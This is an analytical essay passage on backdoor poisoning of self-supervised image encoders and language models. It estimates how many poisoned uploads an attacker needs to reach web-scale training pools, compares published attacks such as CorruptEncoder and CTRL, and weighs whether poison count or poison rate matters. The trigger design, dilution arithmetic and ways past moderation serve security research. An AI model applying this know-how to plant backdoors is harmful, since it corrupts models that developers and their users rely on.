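Someone who runs a website can see when a program downloads its pictures. Researchers who bought expired domains could recognise dataset downloads, but only because they knew the dataset's list and controlled six domains on it. A site owner without a list would see only another crawler and couldn't tell whether the pictures ended up in a training set. On Instagram, the company can copy images internally, so the person who posted them would probably see nothing.

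An attacker can't tell whether enough poisoned images have got into the pool, which mostly makes it harder to decide how many to post. This uncertainty matters less once the encoder is public. Meta releases DINOv2's weights, for example, so an attacker could download the encoder and test the trigger on it.

### Moderation and recompression

Content moderation removes some images before a developer sees them. Siméoni and colleagues describe Instagram's moderation as helping to prevent harmful content. Moderation aimed at violence or nudity is unlikely to remove a picture of a Rottweiler with a small coloured square on it, and so is DINOv2's filter for sexual content. Rules against spam may be a bigger obstacle, since an account that posts thousands of similar pictures could attract attention. These are all inferences, because the data sections of the Meta papers describe no tests with poisoned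 images.

Filters also miss some of the images they target. After an outside investigation, LAION compared its list of 5.8 billion links with hashes of known child abuse images and found 2,236 matches that its filters had missed. Many of those links were probably dead by then, and nobody had placed the images there to poison a model, but the number is more than three times the 650 poisons in the standard experiment. LAION could find these matches because child protection organisations keep lists of known images, but no such list would exist for newly made poisons.

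Recompression could weaken an attack without removing any image. Platforms commonly resize and compress uploads, and the many changed pictures in CC-3M suggest that ordinary websites do too. A large coloured patch would probably survive, since Saha and colleagues' attack worked even though training cropped and distorted the images. Recompression is more likely to damage a faint trigger made of small pixel changes. The size of the effect is unknown because the published descriptions of the Instagram pools give no details of the images' compression.

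### How many uploads a developer would collect

If a developer samples images at random, the expected number of poisons in the pool is

$$E = u \times p$$

where *u* is the number of poisons the attacker uploads and *p* is the probability that the developer collects any one eligible image. SEER's images were a random sample. For DINOv3, random sampling is an assumption. To calculate *p*, one also needs the total number of eligible public images on Instagram, which neither team reports. The table therefore uses two invented totals, 100 billion and 1 trillion, to show how the result changes. All the figures that follow from them are arithmetic.

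| Assumed total of eligible images | Pool | Sampling rate *p* | Poisons expected from 1,000 uploads | Uploads needed to expect 650 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | DINOv3, 17 billion | 17% | 170 | 3,800 |
| 100 billion | SEER, 1 billion | 1% | 10 | 65,000 |
| 1 trillion | DINOv3, 17 billion | 1.7% | 17 | 38,000 |
| 1 trillion | SEER, 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 | 650,000 |

SEER's training set was the whole pool. The figures for DINOv3 describe its pool before curation, and the clustering step in curation kept only about a tenth of the images. If poisoned images survived that step at the same rate as the rest, an attacker would have to upload about ten times as many to get the same number into the training set.

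The number of poisons that get in can differ from the expected number. If the developer picks each image independently at a 17% rate, between about 147 and 193 of 1,000 uploaded poisons will get in 95% of the time. At a 0.1% rate, there is a 37% chance that none gets in. If the developer instead samples whole accounts, an attacker who posts everything from one account gets either all 1,000 poisons in or none. The average stays the same, but the result varies much more.

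On these assumptions, getting hundreds of poisons into DINOv3's pool would take thousands or tens of thousands of uploads. That is a lot of work for one person by hand, but automated accounts could do it if the platform failed to block them. Reaching a fixed share of the pool is far harder. Random sampling leaves the share of poisons roughly unchanged, so to make up 0.5% of the pool, the attacker would have to supply about 0.5% of all eligible images, which is 500 million uploads with the lower total. The sceptics' claim that attackers lack access is therefore strong for attacks that need a fixed percentage of the pool, but weak if a few hundred poisons are enough.

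### Evidence of real attacks

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* also reports a search for split-view attacks that had already happened. The researchers looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. For CC-3M, where they had the original images, they compared the visual content of the old and new images on every domain that hosted more than ten. They found one domain that fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded the dataset then would have received the advertisement in place of the original images, so a change of owner can alter training data even when nobody intends an attack.

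"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" compares the original November 2021 release of LAION-400M with copies the researchers downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, about 183 million images had changed. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. They knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

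That result is only partly reassuring. It covers two captioned datasets and nothing after August 2022, the date of the latest download. The LAION-400M check compared pictures by their CLIP features, which might barely change if an attacker added only a small mark. It also looked for pictures that had changed after a list came out, so it would miss poisons that someone uploaded to Instagram or their own website before a developer collected them.

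## How many images of the target category an attacker needs

An attacker who can get several hundred images into a pool still has to decide what those images should show. If the data were labeled, the attacker could put the trigger on any picture and change its label to "Rottweiler". Unlabeled images have no labels to change, so their content has to link the trigger to Rottweilers, usually by combining the trigger and the look of a Rottweiler in the same image.

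The number of such images the attacker needs depends on whether those images must make up a large share of all Rottweiler pictures, as the sceptical argument assumes.

### Why the trigger has to appear with the category

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, compared training with and without labels, using the invisible trigger from their attack, CTRL. They first added the trigger to 1% of the training images, drawn from all categories, and trained a classifier with labels. It assigned every triggered test image to the target category. In feature space, though, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, well away from real pictures of that category, and the two groups shared only the label. They also trained an encoder without labels, this time adding the trigger to pictures of the target category, and the triggered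 images mixed with the clean ones.

An attacker who poisons unlabeled data needs that mixing because whoever uses the encoder later trains a classifier on clean pictures, which don't contain the trigger. The classifier can assign triggered images to the target category only if the encoder already places them near images of that category.

To explain the mixing, Li and colleagues assume that the features of a triggered picture are a weighted average of the features of the picture, *x*, and those of the trigger, *r*. The trigger's weight is α. They note that this holds only approximately, and only for encoders that mix features in this way. Training makes two views of each poison similar, and under the assumption that similarity has three parts:

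$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

Here *f* gives the features, and the plus sign marks the second view. None of the products can exceed 1. If α is one half, the first part (picture with picture) and the second (trigger with trigger) contribute at most a quarter each. The views can match fully only if the third part supplies the remaining half, which requires the trigger's features to resemble the picture's. The trigger therefore ends up near Rottweilers if every *x* is a Rottweiler, but not near any single category if *x* ranges over all of them. This would fit the weak effect Saha and colleagues saw when they pasted triggers on pictures of every kind.

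A trigger can also be too strong. Li and colleagues derive a lower bound of α − ε/(2(1−α)) on the average similarity between a triggered image from another category and a clean image of the target, where ε measures how far training falls short of a perfect match. The bound rises with α and then falls. In their tests on CIFAR-10, as they strengthened the trigger, the share of triggered images' nearest neighbours that came from the target category rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0.

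*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bases its attack, CorruptEncoder, on a different account of the link. If one random crop of a picture shows only a Rottweiler and the other shows only the trigger, training pushes the encoder to give the two similar features. The poisoned images therefore show the object and the trigger separately, on an unrelated background. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that both crops came from neighbouring parts of the picture, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to about 1%. This is good evidence that the attack works by getting the object and the trigger into separate crops.

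Saha and colleagues' attack almost vanished when only one of the two views contained the trigger, which seemed to rule this mechanism out. The results may be compatible, though this is an inference. In their test, both views would usually still show the Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them by the dog without using the trigger. In CorruptEncoder, one crop has the dog and the other has the trigger, so the encoder has little else to match them by.

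Both accounts explain why poisons have to show the category, but not how many the attacker needs, because they consider one poison at a time. Clean Rottweilers do not appear in the formula at all. Two ratios could matter:

- the share of triggered training images that show a Rottweiler, which is 100% however many clean Rottweilers there are;
- the share of Rottweiler images that carry the trigger, which shrinks with every clean Rottweiler.

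Whether a model mistakes a triggered bicycle for a Rottweiler seems to depend mainly on the first ratio. But if the trigger has to become part of the category's usual context, as Saha and colleagues suggest, the second ratio should matter too. This distinction is an inference from their explanations, and the sceptical argument about dilution within a category holds only if the second ratio is decisive.

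### What half a category means on the web

On ImageNet-100, a poison rate of 0.5% covers half of the target category, and a rate of 1% covers all of it. STL-10 has only ten categories, so Qian and colleagues needed a rate of 5% to poison half of one. In these experiments, the researchers alter pictures already in the dataset, so each poisoned picture replaces a clean one of the target.

An attacker on the web can't remove other people's pictures and can only add to them. If a collection holds *C* clean images of the category, the number of poisons needed to reach a share *s* is

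$$n = C \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Saha and colleagues got their strongest results at a 1% poisoning rate, where every image of the target category was poisoned. Those runs have no equivalent on the web, because an attacker can't poison all of a category's images by uploading more of them.

The table applies this formula to a collection of 1.689 billion images, the size of DINOv3's LVD-1689M. The only assumptions are the three frequencies, which were chosen to cover a wide range. The 5% column uses the share at which Saha and colleagues' attack failed on ImageNet-100.

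| Target category | Assumed frequency | Clean images | Poisons to reach half | Poisons to reach 5% | Share reached by 650 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 in 10 million | 169 | 169 | 9 | 79% |
| Middling | 1 in 100,000 | 16,890 | 16,890 | 889 | 3.7% |
| Common | 1 in 1,000 | 1,689,000 | 1,689,000 | 88,895 | 0.04% |

If a target category has 650 clean images, about 1 in every 2.6 million images in the collection, the laboratory's 650 poisons would make up half of the category. They would outnumber the clean images of any rarer target. For a common target, the attacker would need 1.7 million poisons, which is a fifth of the 8.4 million that make up 0.5% of the whole collection. So even if the poisons' share of the category determines whether the attack succeeds, the attacker's task is much easier than the poison rate alone suggests, except for very common targets.

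The table counts the poisoned images that reach the training set, not the images the attacker uploads. The attacker also doesn't know *C*. Someone who wants to dominate a training set's Rottweiler pictures can only guess how many the developer will collect, and might be off by a factor of ten.

It isn't even clear which pictures belong to the category. ImageNet-100 has a fixed list of Rottweilers, but an encoder trained without labels isn't given that list. Its features may group Rottweilers with Dobermans, or with all black dogs, so the relevant *C* could be far larger. However, when Saha and colleagues put the trigger on only a tenth of the pictures in each of ten cat classes, triggered images still moved towards cats. Poisoning a small share of a broad category may therefore be enough to have some effect.

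### Evidence on whether the share matters

Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a rough test, which they did not set out to make, of whether the poisons' share of a category matters when their number and rate stay the same. Both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size, but CIFAR-10 divides them into ten categories of 5,000 and CIFAR-100 into a hundred categories of 500. A 1% poison rate means 500 poisons in either dataset, which is equivalent to a tenth of a category in CIFAR-10 and a whole category in CIFAR-100.

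| Training set | Poisons relative to target category | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |

The attack did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with two of the three training methods, though it should have done much better if the share were decisive. Chance hits explain part of the difference, because an encoder trained on clean data already sends 10% to 12% of triggered images to the target on CIFAR-10, compared with about 1% on CIFAR-100. Subtracting these baselines narrows the gap for SimCLR and BYOL but does not reverse it. Li and colleagues also ran Saha and colleagues' patch attack at the same rate, and it succeeded on 33% to 53% of CIFAR-10 images but only 4% to 6% of CIFAR-100 images.

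The comparison is imperfect because "truck" in CIFAR-10 is a broader category than "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100, and a triggered image can be misclassified in fewer ways when there are only ten categories. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker must poison half of a category.

On CIFAR-100, the attack on SimCLR succeeded more often with more poisons: 12% of the time with 50, 34% with 150, 59% with 250 and 69% with 500 (counts calculated from the stated poisoning rates). Most of the gain came by 250 poisons, which equals half the category. The number of poisons, their share of the dataset and their share of the category all rose together, so their effects can't be separated. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report close to 50% success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. That would be 250 images, or 5% of the category, but they describe it as 100 out of 50,000, which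 is 0.2%. With either count, the attack worked about half the time while most of the target category was clean.

### Attacks that need fewer reference images

An attacker makes poisons from reference images, which are clean pictures of the target category, and can need fewer reference images than poisons. Saha and colleagues' attack uses one reference image per poison, since each poison is a different Rottweiler photograph with a patch on it. Two later attacks make many poisons from a few reference images. The table compares these two attacks with CTRL and with Noisy Alignment, the attack by Chen and colleagues. Some of the poison counts are calculated.

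Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, present the earliest of the two.

| Attack | Training set | Reference images | Poisons | Success | What the attacker must know about later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 500 (1%) | 50–90% | The exact picture to misclassify and the wrong category for it |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 1,000 (1%) | 40–100% | The same |
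| CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 3 | 650 (0.5%) | 72–96% | One category that the later task includes |
| CTRL, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One per poison | 500 (1%) | 62–85% | One category that the later task includes |
| | CIFAR-100 | One per poison | 500 (1%) | 42–84% | The same |
| | ImageNet-100 | One per poison | 1,300 (1%) | 20–39% | The same |
| Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | As many as poisons | 2,500 (5%) | 73–86% | One category that the later task includes |
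| | ImageNet-100 | As many as poisons | 650 (0.5%) | 65–97% | The same |

None of the four assumes that the attacker knows the encoder's architecture or training method.

#### PoisonedEncoder

PoisonedEncoder has no trigger, so it doesn't create a backdoor in the usual sense. The attacker picks one picture, such as a photograph of a certain stop sign, and wants later systems to misclassify it. Each poisoned image combines that picture with a reference image, so that the encoder learns to represent the two similarly. Liu and colleagues usually attacked one picture per trial and ran ten trials, so a success rate of 80% means the attack worked on eight of ten pictures.

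They also report one result on the full ImageNet dataset, where seven in ten attacks succeeded. The later task was a two-way choice between whether or not a person was wearing a face mask. At their standard 1% rate, the attack would work out to nearly 13,000 poisoned images.

The success of PoisonedEncoder doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. Li and colleagues tested whether its poisons would make an encoder misread any image with a trigger, and found success rates at chance level on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to a patch trigger and got success rates of 44% to 77% on four tasks, but only 7% with Rottweiler as the target.

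#### CorruptEncoder

CorruptEncoder uses only three reference images. Zhang and colleagues combined the objects in those images with many unrelated backgrounds to make 650 poisoned images. In their tests, CorruptEncoder succeeded far more often than Saha and colleagues' attack, which used 650 reference images and had success rates of 1% to 14% on the same four tasks.

More reference pictures still helped. With pet breeds as the later task, the basic version reached 72%. An extended version reached 94% with five extra pictures of the target and 98% with ten, without more poisons in total. Zhang and colleagues explain that the later classifier has to recognise the reference objects correctly. If it mistakes one for something else, the trigger leads to the wrong category. Three unclear or untypical pictures could therefore ruin the attack.

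The attacker needs to know very little about the later task. Zhang and colleagues poisoned one encoder with African hunting dog as the target and tested it on three tasks that included that category. In each task, about 90% or slightly more of the triggered images were classified as the target. But they took their three reference images from the test set of the task they were attacking, as Liu and colleagues did with their fifty reference images. A real attacker would probably use pictures from elsewhere, which could match the later task less well.

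CorruptEncoder did much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. The extended version, with the original reference images, succeeded on 55% of triggered images with MoCo v2, 42% with SimCLR, 26% with SimSiam and 20% with BYOL. With BYOL and SimSiam, pasting a patch on 650 target pictures worked better. Part of the difference may come from training time. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, compared with 200 in Zhang and colleagues' MoCo v2 runs, and CorruptEncoder's success reached 60% to 80% within the first 100 passes and then often declined. Three reference images can therefore be enough, but success varies with the training method and possibly with training time.

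#### CTRL and Noisy Alignment

CTRL and Noisy Alignment do little to reduce the number of reference images. CTRL's trigger covers the whole picture, so most crops still contain it, but this advantage depends on how the developer alters images during training. Blurring is common in contrastive learning, but Li and colleagues did not blur their training images. When Chen and colleagues removed blurring from their CIFAR-10 tests, CTRL's success rate rose from 11–22% to 40–81%.

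Noisy Alignment's poisons combine a reference image with a triggered picture of something unrelated, to train the encoder both to link the trigger to the target and to ignore what the triggered picture shows. On ImageNet-100, success was still above 50% at a poison rate of 0.2%, which works out to about 260 images, or a fifth of a category. On CIFAR-10, the attack stopped improving at around 1,000 reference images, compared with the 2,500 that Chen and colleagues normally used.

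An attacker may not have a particular category in mind. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) considers an attacker who has only unlabeled images and must choose which to poison. It compares random selection with two other methods, one of which clusters similar images. The co-occurrence argument requires only a set of images that look alike, so a cluster can replace a named category. The paper's default poisoning rate on ImageNet-100 is 0.6%, which works out to about 760 images, more than half the size of a category.

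CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder thus reduce the work of collecting images, but the attacker must still upload many poisons, such as the 650 made from three reference images. Copy detection may also match these poisons more easily because they share so few originals.

### Whether generated images remove the scarcity

Image generators can produce hundreds of different pictures of almost any familiar object, so in principle an attacker no longer has to find or photograph reference images. An attack like CorruptEncoder could then use many varied objects instead of three, which would lower the risk that all of them are atypical.

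For common targets, though, reference images were never scarce. Anyone can find hundreds of Rottweiler photographs online. Generators would help most with objects that people rarely photograph, but those objects are also likely to be the rarest in a generator's training data, so it may draw them wrongly. Generators also don't change the share of a category that an attacker must poison. If the attacker has to match 1.7 million clean images, a generator makes the pictures easy to produce, but uploading them and getting a developer to collect them remains hard.

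The experiments behind the four attacks used reference images from standard datasets of real pictures, so they don't show whether an encoder would treat generated Rottweilers as Rottweilers. Their closest evidence is a test in which Chen and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 but took the reference images from other datasets. With MoCo v2, success fell from 85% to 77% when the references showed other ImageNet categories, to 59% with STL-10 and to 43% with the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10. The attack tolerated a considerable mismatch, which suggests that good generated images could work. But accuracy on clean images also changed with each source, so the later task probably changed too, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of unusual reference images.

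### Rare targets and common ones

The category-share arithmetic favours rare targets, and some experiments tested the extreme case of categories that were absent from the clean training data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CorruptEncoder reached 90% attack success for African hunting dog with an encoder trained on 100 other ImageNet categories. It reached 93% both with an encoder trained on MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes, and with one trained on SUN397, a set of places. PoisonedEncoder succeeded nine times in ten on the face-mask task with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. In these cases the poisons were probably the only training images that showed the target, so they made up close to 100% of its images.

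Rarity can also hurt the attacker, because the later classifier has to recognise the target and may fail to if the encoder has seen few examples. When Liu and colleagues tried each of ten target categories, the attack succeeded every time for most of them but only 11% of the time for "dog". The classifier classified only half of ordinary dog pictures correctly, compared with about 72% for the categories that were easy to attack.

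The problem is clearer in captioned data. Zhang and colleagues repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on half a million captioned images. It succeeded 94% of the time for street signs and 96% for ski masks, but almost never for Rottweilers, komondors (a breed of dog) and lorikeets (a kind of parrot). They attribute the failures to a lack of training images with captions naming those animals, which meant the model never connected the name with the animal. When they added poisons that taught this connection, success rose to between 57% and 89%. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a rare category by supplying the missing examples, at least when captions are available.

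A rare target is also less useful to the attacker. A backdoor that makes an encoder treat triggered pictures as komondors has little use against a system that sorts road signs, though it may still cause errors there. Li and colleagues found that triggered images cause errors even when the later task lacks the target category. When they trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to classify CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56% on clean images to 21% on triggered ones. Triggered images tended to be classified into categories similar to the original target, such as "bus" or "train" when the target was "truck". But the attacker has less control over these errors than when the task includes the chosen target.

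Common categories such as people, cars and road signs matter to far more users, and an encoder is likely to represent them well. An attacker would find them the hardest to dominate, if the attack requires dominating a category at all.

An attacker may be able to get around this, because a common category contains many rare ones. In Saha and colleagues' ImageNet-1k experiment, Rottweiler poisons also made the model classify triggered images as Dobermans and other breeds. A system that only labels pictures as "dog" would have counted all those errors as dogs. An attacker who wants "dog" could therefore concentrate on one uncommon breed, for which a few hundred poisons might outnumber the clean pictures. This assumes that the effect would spread from the breed to dogs in general in an encoder trained on more than a billion images, which is a conjecture.

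## Whether the number or the share of poisons matters as datasets grow

An attacker could plausibly get hundreds of poisons into a web-scale pool, and perhaps thousands, but almost no one could insert millions. Whether a few hundred are enough depends on how the number needed changes as the clean data grow. Adding clean data always lowers the share of poisons, but it may not weaken the backdoor.

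### Three rules for extrapolating

The standard experiment used about 650 poisons, which made up 0.5% of ImageNet-100 and half of the target category. Each of these three figures suggests a rule for larger datasets:

- **Constant rate:** the attacker always needs 0.5% of the training set.
- **Constant count:** the attacker always needs about 650 poisons.
- **Constant share of the target category:** the attacker always needs as many poisons as there are clean images of the target.

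The table applies the rules to the training sets of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The figures for those two sets are calculated from the rules, and those in the last two rows also depend on an assumption about how common the target is.

| Rule | ImageNet-100 | LVD-142M | LVD-1689M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 0.5% | 650 | 710,000 | 8.4 million |
| Constant count | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Half of a category that is 1 in 100,000 web images | 650 | 1,400 | 16,900 |
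| Half of a category that is 1 in 1,000 web images | 650 | 142,000 | 1.7 million |

For LVD-1689M, the constant-rate estimate is 13,000 times the constant-count estimate. The category-share rule usually gives an estimate between the two. For example, LVD-142M is 1,100 times larger than ImageNet-100, where 1 in 100 images shows a Rottweiler. If only 1 in 100,000 images in LVD-142M did, it would contain about 1,400 Rottweiler images, compared with 1,300 in ImageNet-100. Under the category-share rule, the attacker would then need only about twice as many poisons as in the laboratory.

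Each rule has a plausible mechanism, though these mechanisms are inferred. Training reduces the average loss over all images, and 650 poisons in LVD-1689M are one image in 2.6 million. Learning the trigger would barely change that average, so a network with limited capacity might learn more common features instead, which favours the constant-rate rule. But almost no clean image contains the trigger, so training on clean data would do little to make the network unlearn it. Seeing the trigger a fixed number of times might therefore be enough, however much other data there is. The category-share rule follows if the trigger works by becoming part of the target's usual context, because clean pictures of the target would weaken that association.

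### Why the ImageNet-1k run cannot decide

The ImageNet-1k run by Saha and colleagues comes closest to testing these rules on unlabeled images. It used the same target and trigger as their Rottweiler run on ImageNet-100, but twice as many poisons, covering the whole category instead of half, and a lower poison rate, 0.1% instead of 0.5%. The attack should therefore be stronger on ImageNet-1k under the constant-count and category-share rules, and weaker under the constant-rate rule. False positives for Rottweiler fell from about 9% of the eligible validation images to about 2%, which seems to favour the constant-rate rule.

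But ImageNet-1k also has ten times as many categories, including many other dog breeds, so any single category gets fewer errors. With clean encoders, the probe assigned about 0.5% of triggered images to Rottweiler on ImageNet-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1k. The attack multiplied these false positives by about 18 on ImageNet-100 and 19 on ImageNet-1k (calculated from the counts). It therefore looks much weaker on ImageNet-1k when measured by the share of triggered images assigned to Rottweiler, but equally strong when measured by the increase over clean encoders.

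A cleaner test would keep the 650 poisoned Rottweilers, add clean pictures from the other 900 categories, and fit the probe on the original 100 categories. The number of poisons and their share of the category would stay the same, and only the overall poisoning rate would fall. The test would need many targets because results vary widely between them. It would also cover only a tenfold increase in data, up to the size of ImageNet-1k, while LVD-1689M is 1,300 times larger than that.

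No study published by early October 2026 appears to have tested a fixed number of poisons in progressively larger unlabeled image collections. The best evidence on dilution comes from captioned images and text.

### Captioned images

Carlini and Terzis tested dilution on their CLIP-style models, using Conceptual Captions, with 3 million image-text pairs, as their main dataset. With 300 poisons (0.01%), the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time when the model classified images by comparing them with category names. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture needed far fewer poisons, and succeeded 40% of the time with three.

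They then shrank the dataset to as few as 50,000 pairs while keeping the number of poisons fixed. Measuring success rates precisely would have required training too many models, so they used a score that compares the similarity of the encoder's features for two unrelated pictures containing the trigger with the similarity for two ordinary pictures. With 300 poisons, the score stayed almost constant from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, the score stayed steady up to a million pairs but dropped at two and three million.

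Carlini and Terzis suggest that once a dataset contains enough poisons, it can grow without weakening the attack. This is evidence against the constant-rate rule in its simple form, since a sixtyfold fall in the rate made almost no difference. But the results also fit a minimum rate far below 0.5%:

| Poisons | Training pairs | Poison rate (arithmetic) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | Strong |
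| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | Strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | Strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.0038% | Weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker |

A threshold poisoning rate of about 0.005% would explain every row. Ruling it out would require diluting the 300 poisons further, for instance in 12 million pairs, where their rate would match that of 75 poisons in 3 million. If the same threshold applied to unlabeled images, which is pure speculation, an attacker would need about 7,100 poisons in LVD-142M and 84,000 in LVD-1689M.

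The attack on a single picture also fits neither simple rule. Carlini and Terzis repeated it on 15 million pairs from another dataset, YFCC, where 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time, and concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But 15 in 15 million is the same rate as three in 3 million, so success should have been equal under the constant-rate rule and higher under the constant-count rule. Success instead fell by half. Some of that may be chance, since each success rate comes from 32 models, and the two datasets also have different kinds of captions.

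Captions make the attacker's task easier because a caption can name the target no matter what the triggered picture shows. Training the model to match pictures with captions then moves its representations of those pictures closer to those of the words for the target. Carlini and Terzis point out that captions are still less direct than labels, because the model can also reduce its loss by changing how it represents the text.

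The stable score is also weak evidence of which category triggered images end up in. It shows that they resemble each other, but they could do so without resembling the target, as in some of Dai and colleagues' tests on encoders trained without labels. Dilution could therefore weaken the cluster's link to the target while leaving the cluster intact. Carlini and Terzis also found that a backdoor could work when the model classified images using category names but fail with a linear probe.

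Their tests of model size are more worrying for web-scale encoders. A network with one million parameters (the adjustable weights) never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. DINOv3's largest network has 7 billion parameters. If rare triggers are hard to learn because of limited capacity, larger encoders may partly offset dilution.

### Text

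The strongest evidence for a constant count comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which earlier research found best for a given amount of computing power, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained three models for each combination. The poison's backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

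The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 in models of every size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

Model size and dataset size grew together in this experiment. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their size might have offset the dilution of the poisons. To separate the two effects over a fourfold range of data, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again followed the number of poisons the model had seen, at poison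 rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a finished model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

The paper acknowledges that it covers a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more poisons. It also doesn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisons had been arranged.

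A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), did track backdoors through these later stages. It included tests at a 0.1% poison rate. In one evaluation of models with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters, average success stayed below 9% at every stage. But for one type of poison, success in the larger model rose from 0.8% after pretraining to 8.7% after fine-tuning, so later training does not always weaken a backdoor. Success varied widely between runs, and a test at one fixed rate cannot show whether the count or the rate matters.

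*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that damage to a language model grows with the poison rate, roughly as a power law. Damage here means how much worse the model gets at predicting clean text, not whether a backdoor works, so this finding and the constant-count result could both be true. A few hundred poisons among billions of documents could create a backdoor without noticeably affecting ordinary performance.

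Results from language models are hard to apply to image encoders mainly because an unlabeled image doesn't contain the output the attacker wants. A poisoned document contains both the trigger and that output, so a language model trained to predict the next token learns directly from each poison what to write after the trigger. An unlabeled image can only influence which images the encoder groups together.

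Still, experiments on three kinds of model found similar thresholds when measured by count:

| Model | Failed or weakened at | Worked at | Rate where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled encoder, Saha and colleagues | 65 poisons | 650 | 0.5% |
| CLIP-style model, Carlini and Terzis | 75 | 300 | 0.01% |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 100 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The poisoning rates that succeeded differ by a factor of about 3,000, but the numbers of poisons differ by a factor of less than three. This suggests that the number matters more than the share, though the pattern may be partly a coincidence. The experiments define success differently, and researchers tend to try numbers in the hundreds because those look realistic for an attacker. The number of times a model trains on a poison also varies enormously.

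### What the Lethal Dose Conjecture predicts

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that a learner trained on *N* examples can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisons, where *n* is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. The reasoning is that with *N*/*n* poisons in the dataset, a random sample of *n* examples contains one poison on average, so the learner can't rely on getting a clean sample. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows what clean data look like and can remove examples as well as add them.

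The paper proves the limit for three simplified tasks. In one, images fall into *k* equally common categories, and the learner already knows which images belong together but must learn each group's label. The learner needs on the order of *k* examples, so the limit is on the order of *N*/*k*, the size of one category. For this task, the conjecture amounts to a category-share rule.

The same reasoning extends roughly to rare categories, though this is an inference. If Rottweilers appear in 1 in 100,000 images, a learner needs about 100,000 images to get one, so *n* is at least that large. The limit is then at most about 1,400 poisons for LVD-142M and 16,900 for LVD-1689M, as in the table of rules. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the conjecture leaves out constant factors.

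The paper also cites a result by Gao and colleagues that favours the sceptics. They found that defences are possible whenever the number of poisons grows more slowly than the dataset, as a constant number does. One defence that comes close to this limit splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote, so a single poison can change only one vote. DINOv2 and DINOv3 don't use this defence. Instead, one network learns from all the data, so neither result shows that 650 poisons would fail against them.

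The conjecture also considers only one test image at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate attacks on many predictions at once, because each test image could require its own set of poisons. Another inference is that this problem may be smaller for backdoors, since all the images an attacker wants misread contain the same trigger.

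### How often an encoder sees a poison

Counts and rates both leave out how long training lasts. An encoder trains in steps, and at each step it processes one batch of images and adjusts its weights. If *m* is the number of poisons, *S* the number of steps, *B* the number of images per batch and *N* the size of the training set, the total number of times the encoder sees a poison is

$$E = m \times \frac{S \times B}{N}$$

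The fraction (*S* × *B*)/*N* is the number of passes through the data. If developers keep the number of passes constant as their datasets grow, the number of exposures to poisons depends only on the poison count, *m*. If they keep the total amount of training, *S* × *B*, constant, the number of exposures depends only on the poison rate, *m*/*N*.

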